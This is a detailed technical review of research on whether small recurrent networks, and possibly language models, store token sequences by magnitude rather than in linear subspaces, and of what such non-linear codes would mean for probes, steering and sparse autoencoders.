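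The control networks described earlier receive no autoregressive feedback, so they can't use peeling. Swaps had located a separate subspace for each position in all of these networks, yet the magnitude intervention still succeeded in 92, 96 and 98 per cent of cases at sizes 256, 512 and 1,024. Its success rate was much lower at smaller sizes, falling to 76 per cent at size 128, 41 per cent at 64 and 24 per cent at 48. This fits the explanation, because an imitation that relies on many entries with different rates should work less well when there are few entries.

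### Telling the codes apart at size 64

The best evidence for the magnitude code comes from comparing the two kinds of network at size 64. Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the sequence from the hidden state, including a linear probe and an ordinary multilayer neural network. Both of these predict all the tokens at once.

A third probe carries out peeling, using a small non-linear classifier to identify each token. The classifier first rescales the vector to a standard size, which isn't strictly necessary but makes training much faster.

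The fourth probe is a new GRU that has to produce the sequence from the stored hidden state without feedback.

| Test at size 64 | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping subspaces for pairs | 1% | 95% |
| Magnitude intervention | 87% | 41% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| Multilayer probe | 4% | 95% |
| Peeling probe | 97% | 96% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |

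The two kinds of network have hidden states of the same size and store the same kind of sequence, but five of the six tests give very different results. The results in the first column would be hard to explain if the networks with feedback used a linear code like the one in the second column. They must store the sequence in a form that these linear methods miss, and the magnitude formula fits them much better than it fits the other networks.

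Unlike the other probes, the peeling probe decodes both kinds of network almost equally well, so its 97 per cent is not evidence for a magnitude code. It shows only that the networks contain the information in a form that peeling can extract. The failures of the other probes are more informative.

The linear probe's 1 per cent accuracy must refer to whole sequences, because guessing individual tokens from 30 symbols would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The probe may therefore decode some positions well. In the toy model, a linear probe can always identify the first token but not the second, so accuracy at each position would be a good test of whether the trained networks use the same code, but the paper reports only overall figures.

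The new GRU still recovered a quarter of the sequences without feedback, so the result shows only that a GRU of this size has difficulty learning to decode a magnitude code that way. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot decode a magnitude code, which is too strong as a general claim.

The most cautious reading is that the small networks with feedback store earlier tokens at a larger scale and have to remove them before they can read later ones. It is less certain that a token keeps exactly the same direction at every position. If its direction changed slightly with position, peeling could still work, and linear probes could still fail because the larger tokens obscure the smaller ones. But then direction as well as length would encode position, and the networks would conflict with Olah's scaling property less completely than the toy model does.

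### The middle sizes

The paper's introduction lists 128 among the sizes at which networks store tokens in position-specific subspaces. The intervention results for that size contradict this: they are 1 per cent for single tokens and 54 per cent for pairs.

Networks of this size seem to be an intermediate case. The linear probe recovers 31 per cent of sequences, the multilayer probe 55 per cent and the peeling probe all of them. The five networks are unlikely to fall into two groups with different codes, because their results vary little, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for the pair swaps and 3 for the linear probe. Each network may combine both codes, or use a linear code that the swaps capture only partly.

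At size 256, the linear probe recovers 89 per cent of whole sequences, but swapping the subspaces for single tokens works only 18 per cent of the time. This could be because the network stores pairs of adjacent tokens, with a linearly readable feature for each pair at each position. A linear probe could then detect that the second token is a by adding up the features for every first pair that ends in a, such as (a, a), (b, a) and (c, a). But the second token is also part of the second pair, so overwriting the subspace for one pair leaves the old token in the other. A token can therefore be linearly readable without having a subspace that researchers can replace separately.

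### Whether the small networks lack space

Csordás and colleagues think the networks learned the magnitude code because, as described in the previous section, it needs only 30 directions instead of 270. In their view, a network stores tokens in separate subspaces when it has enough space, and by magnitude when it does not.

A lack of dimensions can't be the only reason why the networks with feedback don't use a linear code. Csordás and colleagues report that, at size 64, the networks without feedback repeated 100 per cent of test sequences correctly, after rounding, compared with 97 per cent for the networks with feedback. The networks without feedback did this with a code that linear probes could mostly read, so a hidden state with 64 entries is large enough for a linear code.

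Counting directions also overstates how much space is needed. Tokens at the same position are never present together, so their vectors don't have to be orthogonal, only different enough for the right one to get the highest score. Seven dimensions can hold 56 vectors of length 1 with no two having a dot product above 1/3. If each position had seven dimensions of its own, nine positions would take up 63 of the 64 entries, and the correct token would always outscore the others by at least 2/3. The 270 combinations therefore need far fewer than 270 dimensions. This calculation ignores whatever else the network has to store, such as how much of the sequence it has already produced, and training might not lead to such an efficient arrangement.

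Size seems to matter, judging by the networks with 48 entries. With feedback, they repeated 95 per cent of sequences correctly. Without it, they averaged 88 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so some of them had considerable trouble. Feedback also matters, because peeling depends on it. Together, the results suggest that training finds a magnitude code when feedback makes peeling possible and space is tight, though not necessarily too tight for a linear code. Larger networks with feedback could also have used peeling, but they developed linear subspaces.

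The explanation for pairs has a similar problem. Csordás and colleagues think networks store pairs because pairs help with autoregressive decoding. But at size 64, the networks with feedback show no sign of pairs, while in those without feedback, swapping pairs works much better than swapping single tokens. Part of this gap may again come from the single-token test, which replaces several tokens at once. Pairs may also score high partly because each swap copies two subspaces to change one token.

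A direct test of the counting argument would vary the number of symbols or the maximum length and keep the hidden state the same size. If the argument is right, networks with 512 entries should switch to a magnitude code when the task has enough combinations. The published experiments varied only the size of the hidden state and the presence of feedback.

### How far the result extends

Csordás and colleagues, who presented the paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, tested only GRUs, on one artificial task, and found a magnitude code only in small networks. They suspect that other gated recurrent networks would benefit from the same code, and they had some reason to think that transformers might also develop it, but they didn't test either kind of network.

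Some later papers describe the finding without these limits. Braun attributes it to "recurrent networks and reduced-scale LLMs", but the experiments included no language models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites it as showing that recurrent networks use fundamentally non-linear representations for sequence tasks, which leaves out the larger networks, where Csordás and colleagues found linear subspaces for the same task. Each hidden state contains all the positions added together, so Lee and colleagues' term for the code, "concentric", could wrongly suggest that each position has its own sphere of hidden states.

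Nobody seems to have published an exact replication of the experiment or a reply to it, but McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) had already studied a similar task. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, they trained GRUs with 60-entry hidden states to copy sequences of up to six digits. They approximated the hidden state by a sum with one term for each digit, combining the digit's vector with a vector for its position. They then gave this sum to the network's own decoder in place of the real hidden state. The decoder produced the correct sequence 87 per cent of the time when the position vectors depended only on the distance from the start, and more than 99 per cent of the time when they also depended on the distance from the end.

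This result doesn't rule out a magnitude code, though it may look like evidence for a linear one. The method multiplies every entry of the digit's vector by every entry of the position's vector. If the position vectors differ only in length, the result is the digit's vector at different scales, as in the toy model. McCoy and colleagues also gave their networks an easier task. Ten digits in six positions make 60 combinations, as many as the hidden state has entries, so there was much less pressure to share directions.

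Their finding about the distance from the end may also be relevant to GRUs that store tokens by magnitude. In the simplified calculation at the start of this section, the first token's weight is 1 after one token, 0.71 after two and 0.64 after three, because each new token partly overwrites the old state. A token's scale therefore depends slightly on how many tokens follow it. The magnitude intervention uses only the distance from the start, which may explain some of its failures.

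### A network that repeats English words

The closest thing to a replication is *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), which tests the code in an LSTM. It uses an existing network that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. The network reads words as sequences drawn from 42 phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It has a reading layer and an output layer, each with 128 units, and its designers chose the smallest version that could repeat every training word. It also repeats 97.25 per cent of invented words that follow English sound patterns.

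Momeni and colleagues measured how much the state changes when the network reads each phoneme. They joined the LSTM's two states into one vector zᵢ and calculated

Δzᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁

for the i-th phoneme. This change was largest for the first phoneme and became smaller later in the word, as the magnitude code predicts. Consonants also tended to produce changes in similar directions to other consonants, and vowels to other vowels. But the changes for a given phoneme became less similar in direction as its positions grew further apart. In a pure magnitude code, their cosine would stay close to 1.

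Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which a phoneme's vector both shrinks and rotates as its position moves back. They compared several ways of replacing one phoneme with another in the network's state:

- the original formula of Csordás and colleagues;
- a stricter formula, in which each entry's scale can only decay towards a constant;
- the same decay combined with a rotation, whose angle grows in proportion to the position;
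- swaps of separate subspaces for single positions or for neighbouring pairs.

The stricter formula has no linear term βj because, as Momeni and colleagues point out, that term can grow with position, which contradicts the idea that magnitude decays. The spiral edit was more accurate than both the original formula and the subspace swaps. A control experiment showed that the improvement came from the rotation, not the additional parameters. Edits failed more often when they would have produced a sequence of sounds that English doesn't allow. The networks of Csordás and colleagues couldn't show such an effect because they were trained on random sequences.

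The shrinking changes in the hidden state are weaker evidence for a magnitude code than they seem. In the large GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, more entries of the hidden state close as the sequence goes on, so fewer can change at each step. The changes can therefore shrink even if each position has its own subspace, in which case the vectors for the same token at different positions would point in different directions. The edits are better evidence, because the subspace swaps did worse than the spiral.

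Momeni and colleagues studied a different kind of network on a more structured task, so their result doesn't show that tokens also rotate in the small GRUs. But it makes measuring whether they do, which hasn't been done, more important. The original formula allows a token's direction to change with position, and the direction did change in the one other recurrent network that researchers have tested this way.

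## Whether language models store tokens by magnitude

No published study seems to have found a magnitude code in a deployed language model, but few researchers have looked for one. The question is hard to answer because a magnitude code and an ordinary linear code for sequences have the same general form and differ only in how they represent positions.

### Tokens multiplied by positions

Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that language models use this common form, the tensor product representation. Paul Smolensky introduced it in the 1980s, and McCoy and colleagues had previously fitted it to small GRUs. Each item has a vector f, called a filler, and each position has a vector r, called a role. Multiplying an item's filler by its position's role gives a table, f ⊗ r, and the sum of these tables represents the whole sequence.

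Their example is the sequence 2, 1, 7. Suppose that the fillers for 2, 1 and 7 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and that the three roles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sum is then

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry of the filler | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second entry of the filler | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the vector (0, 1, 0) gives the middle column, (0, 1), which is the filler for 1. Zhang and McCoy call this step unbinding. It needs, for each position, a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that position's role and 0 with every other role. Such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthogonal.

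In a magnitude code, the roles are single numbers, such as 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

1·(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) + 0.16·(1, 1) = (1.16, 0.56)

This is still a sum of fillers multiplied by roles, but to unbind the second position, u would have to satisfy 1·u = 0 and 0.4·u = 1, which is impossible. The same problem arises with longer role vectors if they are all multiples of one another. So a tensor product can fit a network's activations well even if the network uses a magnitude code, but if every position can be linearly unbound, the network does not use such a code.

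Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, reach a similar point with matrices. If a model simply added its vectors for "duck" and "capybara", it couldn't distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck. It could keep the order by using two fixed matrices A and B and storing the pair (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

If A and B are random rotations, the vectors Ax and By are nearly orthogonal, and each can be read separately. A magnitude code is the special case in which A leaves x unchanged and B only multiplies y by 0.4.

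### Reasons to expect a magnitude code

Attention can write a magnitude code with very little machinery. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write the output of an attention head as

z = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the vector, or value, that the head reads from the i-th token, and pᵢ is the weight it gives to that token. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. If the head's scores for b, a and c are 0, −0.92 and −1.83, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. These are the weights from the simplified GRU calculation in the previous section.

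Many recent models make this more likely by using rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that determine the attention weights by an angle that depends on position. As Adler and colleagues note for Gemma-2, this keeps absolute position out of the values. In the first layer, a token therefore has the same value at every position, and a single head's output can reflect token order only through the sizes of the attention weights.

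Language models also generate text autoregressively, so they receive their earlier outputs as input, which peeling requires. A second head with the same pattern of weights could collect the tokens already produced. Subtracting its output, suitably rescaled, from the stored sum would then expose the next token. Limited space could also favour a magnitude code, because it needs only one direction per token and the residual stream has to carry many other features at once.

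The argument from compression applies best to state-space models such as Mamba, which process text recurrently and keep a state of fixed size. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) gives the update for one input channel as

hₖ = Ahₖ₋₁ + Bxₖ

Applying it repeatedly gives

hₖ = Bxₖ + ABxₖ₋₁ + A²Bxₖ₋₂ + …

If A multiplied every entry by 0.4, this would be the reversed magnitude code, in which the latest token has the largest magnitude.

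However, the entries of the state can decay at different rates. Suppose there are two entries with decay factors of 0.4 and 0.8, B is (1, 1), and the inputs are x₁ followed by x₂. The state is then

(x₂ + 0.4x₁, x₂ + 0.8x₁)

Twice the first entry minus the second is x₂, and 2.5 times the difference between the second and the first is x₁. Both inputs are linearly readable because their roles, (0.4, 0.8) and (1, 1), are linearly independent. In principle, N different decay rates are enough to recover the last N inputs, though noise would soon hide the small traces of old inputs. Mamba initializes each diagonal entry of A to a different value, −(n + 1), so each entry has its own decay rate. It can also adjust the rates to the input. Compressing the past into a fixed state therefore doesn't by itself produce a magnitude code.

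### Reasons to expect something else

A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token at every layer, and attention can read any of them directly. It can therefore repeat a list by looking up each item in turn, without first compressing the list into one vector. The smallest GRUs, the only networks in which Csordás and colleagues found a magnitude code, had to store the whole sequence in a single vector.

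A model that combines several tokens in one vector can still store them in different directions, because it has many attention heads. If one head attends to the previous token and another to the token before that, each head writes its output through its own matrix, so the two tokens can end up in different directions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as writing to separate "slots", which may themselves be in superposition. They add that the matrices of different heads are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal, so the comparison with their formula is suggestive rather than exact.

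Language also requires a model to access words out of order. Zhang and McCoy use the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should continue with "linguist". If the model had stored the first sentence with later words at larger magnitudes, it would have to remove "student" and "see" before it could read "linguist". It would have to do this before producing any output, so feedback from its output couldn't help, and each removal would use some of the model's limited number of layers.

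A crowded residual stream does not clearly favour a magnitude code either. Superposition saves space by allowing features to interfere with each other, but a magnitude code needs precision. By the earlier estimate, a hundred other active features in 4,096 dimensions typically disturb a reading by about 0.16, which is also the scale of the third token when γ is 0.4. A model could protect the code by reserving some dimensions for it, but that would use up some of the space the code was meant to save.

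### What layer normalisation removes

Transformers usually normalise a vector before an attention head or a feed-forward layer reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by a positive number therefore has practically no effect on the normalised vector.

This rules out one kind of magnitude code, but not all of them. If a vector contains only the token a, scaled by 1 if a comes first or by 0.16 if it comes third, then (1, 0, 0) and (0.16, 0, 0) both become (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), so the position is lost.

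Normalization preserves the relative scales of tokens that share a vector. In the toy model, it changes the activation for b, a, c from (0.4, 1, 0.16) to (−0.34, 1.36, −1.02). The entry for b is still the largest and the entry for c the smallest, and the gap between b and a is still 2.5 times the gap between a and c. Many newer models don't subtract the average, so even the ratios between entries stay the same. A lone token's position can also be recovered if the vector contains another component of known size for comparison.

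Csordás and colleagues' peeling probe supports this, because it rescaled the vector before identifying each token and still worked. Rescaling makes peeling easier, because it enlarges what remains after each subtraction. Layer normalisation is therefore not a strong argument against magnitude codes in transformers.

### Position in the output of attention heads

Adler and colleagues tested whether some attention heads encode position in the size of their output. They calculated how each head in GPT-2 small attends on average, given the types of the tokens involved, and then looked for the heads that departed most from this average. Five of these heads, in the second and third layers, mainly output the position of the current token. For a given token, position explained 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in their output.

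Three of the five heads attend mostly to the beginning-of-text marker. The value they read there is always the same, but the amount of attention they give it depends on the current position, which accounts for 91 to 99.6 per cent of the variance in that amount. These heads could therefore signal position by writing one fixed vector at different lengths.

The length of the vectors the heads wrote was only weakly related to position, with rank correlations of at most 0.31 in absolute value. The coefficient along one axis moved steadily from one sign to the other as position changed, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, while a second coordinate traced an arc. Adler and colleagues conclude that the heads use coordinates along fixed axes rather than magnitude.

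The correlation may be weak partly because they subtracted each head's average output for the current token before measuring length. Suppose a head's attention to the opening marker falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5, with an average of 0.7, and the marker's value is v. The head's contribution shrinks from 0.9v to 0.5v, so its length reflects the position. After subtracting 0.7v, the contribution runs from 0.2v through zero to −0.2v, so its length first falls and then rises. Whether a single number on a fixed axis is a coordinate or a magnitude depends on where one puts zero, and Olah's definition of linearity allows a constant offset.

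The model does use this position code. When Adler and colleagues removed it from the heads that write it, the loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same directions from other heads in the second layer. But the heads that write this code store the current token's position rather than a list of earlier tokens, so the result provides little evidence about whether one token's vector can be a smaller copy of another's. Gemma-2 had no comparable group of early heads, as expected given its rotary encoding.

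### A spiral in state-space models

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two, all with about 150 to 160 million parameters. In one task, each model read 200 random tokens and then a query token, and had to say where the query had occurred in the sequence by outputting a special token for that position. Transformers learned this fastest, while the pure Mamba models did not reach 95 per cent accuracy within 20 million training examples.

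The vectors Mamba2 learned for the 200 answer tokens lay on a two-dimensional spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Transformers developed no such structure, with or without position encodings. The hybrids' vectors moved away from the spiral during training, but those for neighbouring positions stayed close together. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models update their states. Mamba computes each state from the previous one and the current input, while a transformer can attend to all past tokens at every step.

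The spiral resembles the code that Momeni and colleagues proposed for their LSTM. But they studied the network's state, while the spiral in *Retrievit* consists of vectors for the possible answers, such as "position 17". These vectors, which are the same for every sequence, show that the model treats neighbouring positions as similar, but they do not show how its state stores the tokens at those positions.

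The models' errors are also hard to interpret. In a second task, Pantazopoulos and colleagues gave the model a pair of tokens, then a sequence containing that pair several times, and asked for the tokens that followed it. Mamba2 chose the last occurrence more than 80 per cent of the time. This would happen if older tokens were shrinking, but a model given the pair in advance could also overwrite each match with the next. In the position task, the Mamba models first learned the positions at both ends of the sequence, whereas a single steadily decaying scale would favour only one end.

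Hybrids have less need for a compressed code. Inserting just one attention block after every four Mamba blocks greatly improved performance on the second task, where the pair is given at the end, because attention can retrieve what the state has lost. Nobody seems to have published a test for magnitude codes in a Mamba-type language model, hybrid or pure.

### Tensor products in recurrent networks

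Zhang and McCoy trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with a hidden state of 256 entries, to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens drawn from a set of 20. One network read the sequence and a second produced the output. All of them reached perfect accuracy. Zhang and McCoy then fitted a tensor product to the hidden state h after the last input:

h ≈ W·vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

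Here vec writes the table of products as one list, W is a learned matrix, and b is a learned constant. Each filler and each role had 64 entries, so W turned 4,096 products into 256 numbers (or 512 for the LSTM, which has two states).

On average, the fit explained 94 per cent of the variance of the hidden states. When Zhang and McCoy gave the second network the approximation in place of the real hidden state, its output was correct 99.97 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they fitted the approximation to data that lacked six combinations of token and position. The output was still correct 94 per cent of the time on sequences that contained those combinations, so the networks seem to combine tokens and positions systematically.

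None of this rules out a magnitude code. The learned roles had enough dimensions to be linearly independent, but W can still map a token's products with two different roles to vectors that point in the same direction. Zhang and McCoy say that tensor products can capture codes like the one Csordás and colleagues found. They also trained linear probes to identify the token at each position, and the table gives the probes' accuracy as percentages.

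| Position in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM, copying | 100 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

Probes are always most accurate on the token that the network has to output first, and their accuracy mostly falls for later tokens. A magnitude code would produce the same order, because it stores the first output token at the largest magnitude. The simple recurrent networks did not show this pattern, since probes read every position in them almost perfectly.

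A short calculation, which Zhang and McCoy don't make, shows how well linear probes could do if the code were purely one of magnitude. Suppose the activation is the first token's vector plus 0.4 times the second's, and a probe has to identify the second token. Let D be the probe's score for b minus its score for c. To be right about the sequences "a b", "a c", "c b" and "b c", it needs

D(a + 0.4b) > 0 and D(a + 0.4c) < 0

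D(c + 0.4b) > 0 and D(b + 0.4c) < 0

The two activations in the first line differ by 0.4(b − c), so D must increase in the direction b − c. Those in the second line differ by −0.6(b − c), so D must decrease in that direction. A linear probe can't do both, so it must get at least one of the four sequences wrong. Since this holds for any three tokens, the probe gets at least a quarter of all sequences in which the two tokens differ wrong. The same reasoning applies to every position except the one with the largest scale.

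With 20 possible tokens, two positions contain the same token 5 per cent of the time, which raises the limit from 75 to about 76 per cent. The GRUs exceed this limit at nearly every position, so they don't use a pure magnitude code. In the reversing LSTM, three of the six positions fall below it. These networks may combine shrinking with a change of direction, like the spiral code in the LSTM that Momeni and colleagues studied. Low accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, though, because a probe trained for only five passes through the data may not learn to read a very small component, even one with its own direction.

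### Tensor products in language models

Zhang and McCoy applied the same method to three language models, using sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician." They combined 77 occupations, as subject and object, with five verbs to make 29,645 sentences. They then recorded each model's last-layer activation at the full stop. The fillers were the words, and the roles were subject, verb and object. The fits explained 71 per cent of the variance for Qwen3-8B, 64 per cent for OLMo-2-13B and 74 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 90 to 94 per cent for three embedding models.

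The fits leave about a quarter to a third of the variance in the language models unexplained. Some of it may come from how the words combine, since a sum of separate terms can't represent anything that depends on a particular subject-object pair. Zhang and McCoy suggest that training never optimised the vector at the full stop to represent the whole sentence.

As in the recurrent networks, the probes are more informative than the fits. If a model stored the subject and the object purely by magnitude, one of them would have the smaller scale, and no linear probe could identify that noun in much more than 75 per cent of the sentences. In EmbeddingGemma, one of the embedding models, trained probes identified the subject 99.8 per cent of the time and the object 99.9 per cent. Zhang and McCoy also report high accuracies for both roles in the three language models, and the probes they constructed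 by unbinding largely matched the trained ones. These results are the best available evidence that language models do not separate these words by magnitude alone.

Two other results in the paper can't distinguish the codes. In the first, Zhang and McCoy built a detector for each combination of word and role, such as "the object is an actor", and measured how often it responded more strongly to a sentence with that combination than to one without it. The three language models averaged between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent. But even in a magnitude code, a detector that responded to any mention of an actor, regardless of role, would score about 98.7 per cent, because only one in 77 of the sentences without that combination has an actor as its subject.

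They also edited activations by adding the difference between two fillers in the subject role. In all three models, the effects of these edits had correlations above 0.999 with the effects of swapping in activations from another sentence. The magnitude intervention of Csordás and colleagues has the same form, and it worked both in the small networks and in networks with linear subspaces.

The evidence from probes is also narrow. It covers two nouns and a verb in a fixed sentence pattern, at one token in the last layer. The grammatical roles of the words also matter as much as their order. A model that has to remember an arbitrary list could use a different code elsewhere.

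### Many tokens in one vector

Language models can read long sequences out of a single vector. In 2025 Yuri Kuratov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a single input vector for a given text that made an unmodified language model reproduce more than a thousand tokens. The model generates the text autoregressively, so the experiment resembles the task on which small GRUs learned to store tokens by magnitude.

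A single magnitude code could not hold that much. If γ is below 0.5, as it must be when any token can repeat, the thousandth token has a scale below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The smallest positive number that the usual 16-bit and 32-bit formats can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The packed vector must therefore use many directions to distinguish positions, though it could also use differences in scale. The model doesn't write this vector itself, so the experiment shows what it can decode but not how it stores the sequences it reads.

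Researchers could test this more directly by giving a language model random lists to repeat and measuring whether a token's contribution to an activation keeps its direction when the token moves to another position. They could also train a linear probe for each position. Accuracy well above 75 per cent at every position would rule out a pure magnitude code at that point in the model. In a transformer, they would first have to find an activation that contains several list items, because attention may retrieve each item from its own token as the model repeats the list.

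## What non-linear encodings would change for interpretability methods

If a language model stored lists by magnitude, the usual interpretability methods would still produce numbers, and some of them would look normal, so any failure would not be obvious.

### One sequence, three methods

The following example is only an illustration. It uses the toy model with γ = 0.4 and three tokens whose vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sequence b, a, a has the activation

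b + 0.4a + 0.16a = (0.56, 1, 0)

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the code wants to find the second token and change it.

The researcher might start with a linear probe. Fitted to all 27 sequences of three tokens, the best linear regression for whether a is second (1 for yes, 0 for no) is

0.333 + 0.337·(entry for a − 0.52)

For the list b, a, a, a regression predicting whether a is second gives 0.35, barely above the 0.33 one would guess without looking at the activation. For a, b, b it gives about 0.5, although a isn't second. Regressions of this kind explain 84 per cent of the variance in whether a is first, 13 per cent in whether it is second and 2 per cent in whether it is third. Peeling recovers every token, but from the regressions alone the network would seem to forget most of the list as it reads.

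To change the second token from a to c, the researcher could average the activations of all sequences with c in second place and subtract the average for those with a there. The other positions cancel out, which leaves the steering vector 0.4(c − a). The result of adding it to the activation for b, a, a depends on the strength λ:

| λ | New activation | Sequence it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, 1, 0.16) | b, a, c |
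| 1 | (0.16, 1, 0.4) | b, c, a |
| 1.4 | (0, 1, 0.56) | b, c, c |

Only λ = 1 has the intended effect. A weaker edit changes the third token instead of the second, and a stronger one changes both. This happens because the steering vector for the third position, 0.16(c − a), has the same direction as the one for the second. If each position had its own subspace, a poor choice of λ might make the edit fail or garble the second token, but it would not change the third. Someone who saw only the outputs could easily attribute the unintended changes to the general unreliability of steering.

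A sparse autoencoder would give the most misleading result. It needs only the directions a, b and c to reproduce every activation exactly, so its error, the usual warning sign, would be zero. For the sequence b, a, a, it would assign a strength of 1 to b and 0.56 to a. The 0.56 is the sum of 0.4 for a in second position and 0.16 for a in third, but researchers normally read strength as how strongly a feature is present, so they would conclude that a is about half as prominent as b. A larger autoencoder wouldn't separate the two positions, because "a is second" and "a is third" lie on the same line. The highest strengths for a all come from sequences that begin with a, so researchers might well label the direction "begins with a".

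### Why researchers can't simply allow any map

An obvious remedy is to search for non-linear codes as well. In the interchange interventions described earlier, a rotation turned each activation into new coordinates, and researchers copied some of these from one input to another. Any invertible function φ can take the place of the rotation:

h′ = φ⁻¹[m ⊙ φ(h_source) + (1 − m) ⊙ φ(h_base)]

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this allows too much. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. If φ is unrestricted, there is always some φ for which every swap has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five conditions:

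- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

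The proof relies on each activation identifying its input, which lets φ compute anything about that input. φ can put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and keep the rest of the information in the others. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new combination to any activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The output is then correct, but φ has done the computation that the network was supposed to do.

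A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using neural networks whose steps are all reversible. They began with Geiger and colleagues' task, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, the scores for the intermediate results dropped substantially in the third layer, which indicated where the network stored them linearly. With the non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored above 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

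In another experiment, they knew which algorithm the network used, because they had trained it to use that one. The task was to decide, for six objects, whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm evaluates the two statements in brackets and checks whether either is true. Another checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches. On a network that used the bracket algorithm, rotations gave that algorithm a perfect score in the second layer and the other algorithm about 75 per cent. On a network that used the other algorithm, that algorithm scored perfectly and the bracket algorithm scored about 65 per cent. The non-linear maps gave both algorithms almost perfect scores on both networks. Restricting the maps to linear ones allowed the researchers to identify the right algorithm here.

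### Language models with random weights

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when the weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its last condition requires a network that solves the task.

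For the largest model, a non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour the linear representation hypothesis here, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may partly learn the task.

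In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues used the same names in the training and test sentences. When they used different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model, but on the trained model the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well. This makes the result less bleak, because the maps for the untrained model had apparently memorised facts about particular names, while those for the trained model had learned something more general.

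They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to believe that a feature is linear can restrict φ to linear maps. Otherwise they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for doing this. Researchers who trained probes had the same debate some years earlier and never settled it. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They commonly use linear regression to relate brain activity to computational models, but some find arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others find them needlessly restrictive.

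### Maps with few parameters

Researchers can also allow non-linear codes but restrict φ to a narrow family chosen to test a specific hypothesis, as Csordás and colleagues did with their magnitude formula. For a hidden state with 64 entries, the formula has 2,176 parameters, and the rotation used in the competing linear method has 2,016. By this crude count, the two methods are about equally flexible.

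Unlike an unrestricted map, the formula can also fail, and it usually did in the smallest networks without feedback. This kind of test can therefore still be informative despite the theorem.

A success is harder to interpret than a failure, because the formula also worked in the largest networks, which use linear subspaces. A test with a restricted map can therefore refute a hypothesis, but it confirms one only if other codes would fail the same test. The restriction is also a weaker safeguard if researchers try one family of maps after another until something works, because they have then effectively searched a much larger family. Csordás and colleagues had an independent reason to try an exponential formula, since the update gates closed gradually.

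A stricter test, suggested by the experiment with new names, would be to fit the formula without certain combinations of token and position, such as "c is fourth", and then use it to make those edits. In a magnitude code, all tokens share the same scale at a given position, so the edits should still work, whereas a map that had memorised each combination would fail. Testing on new sequences alone isn't enough, because in the experiment with six objects the non-linear maps matched the wrong algorithm on new examples too. Even the stricter test couldn't distinguish a magnitude code from other systematic codes, such as a tensor product with separate directions for positions.

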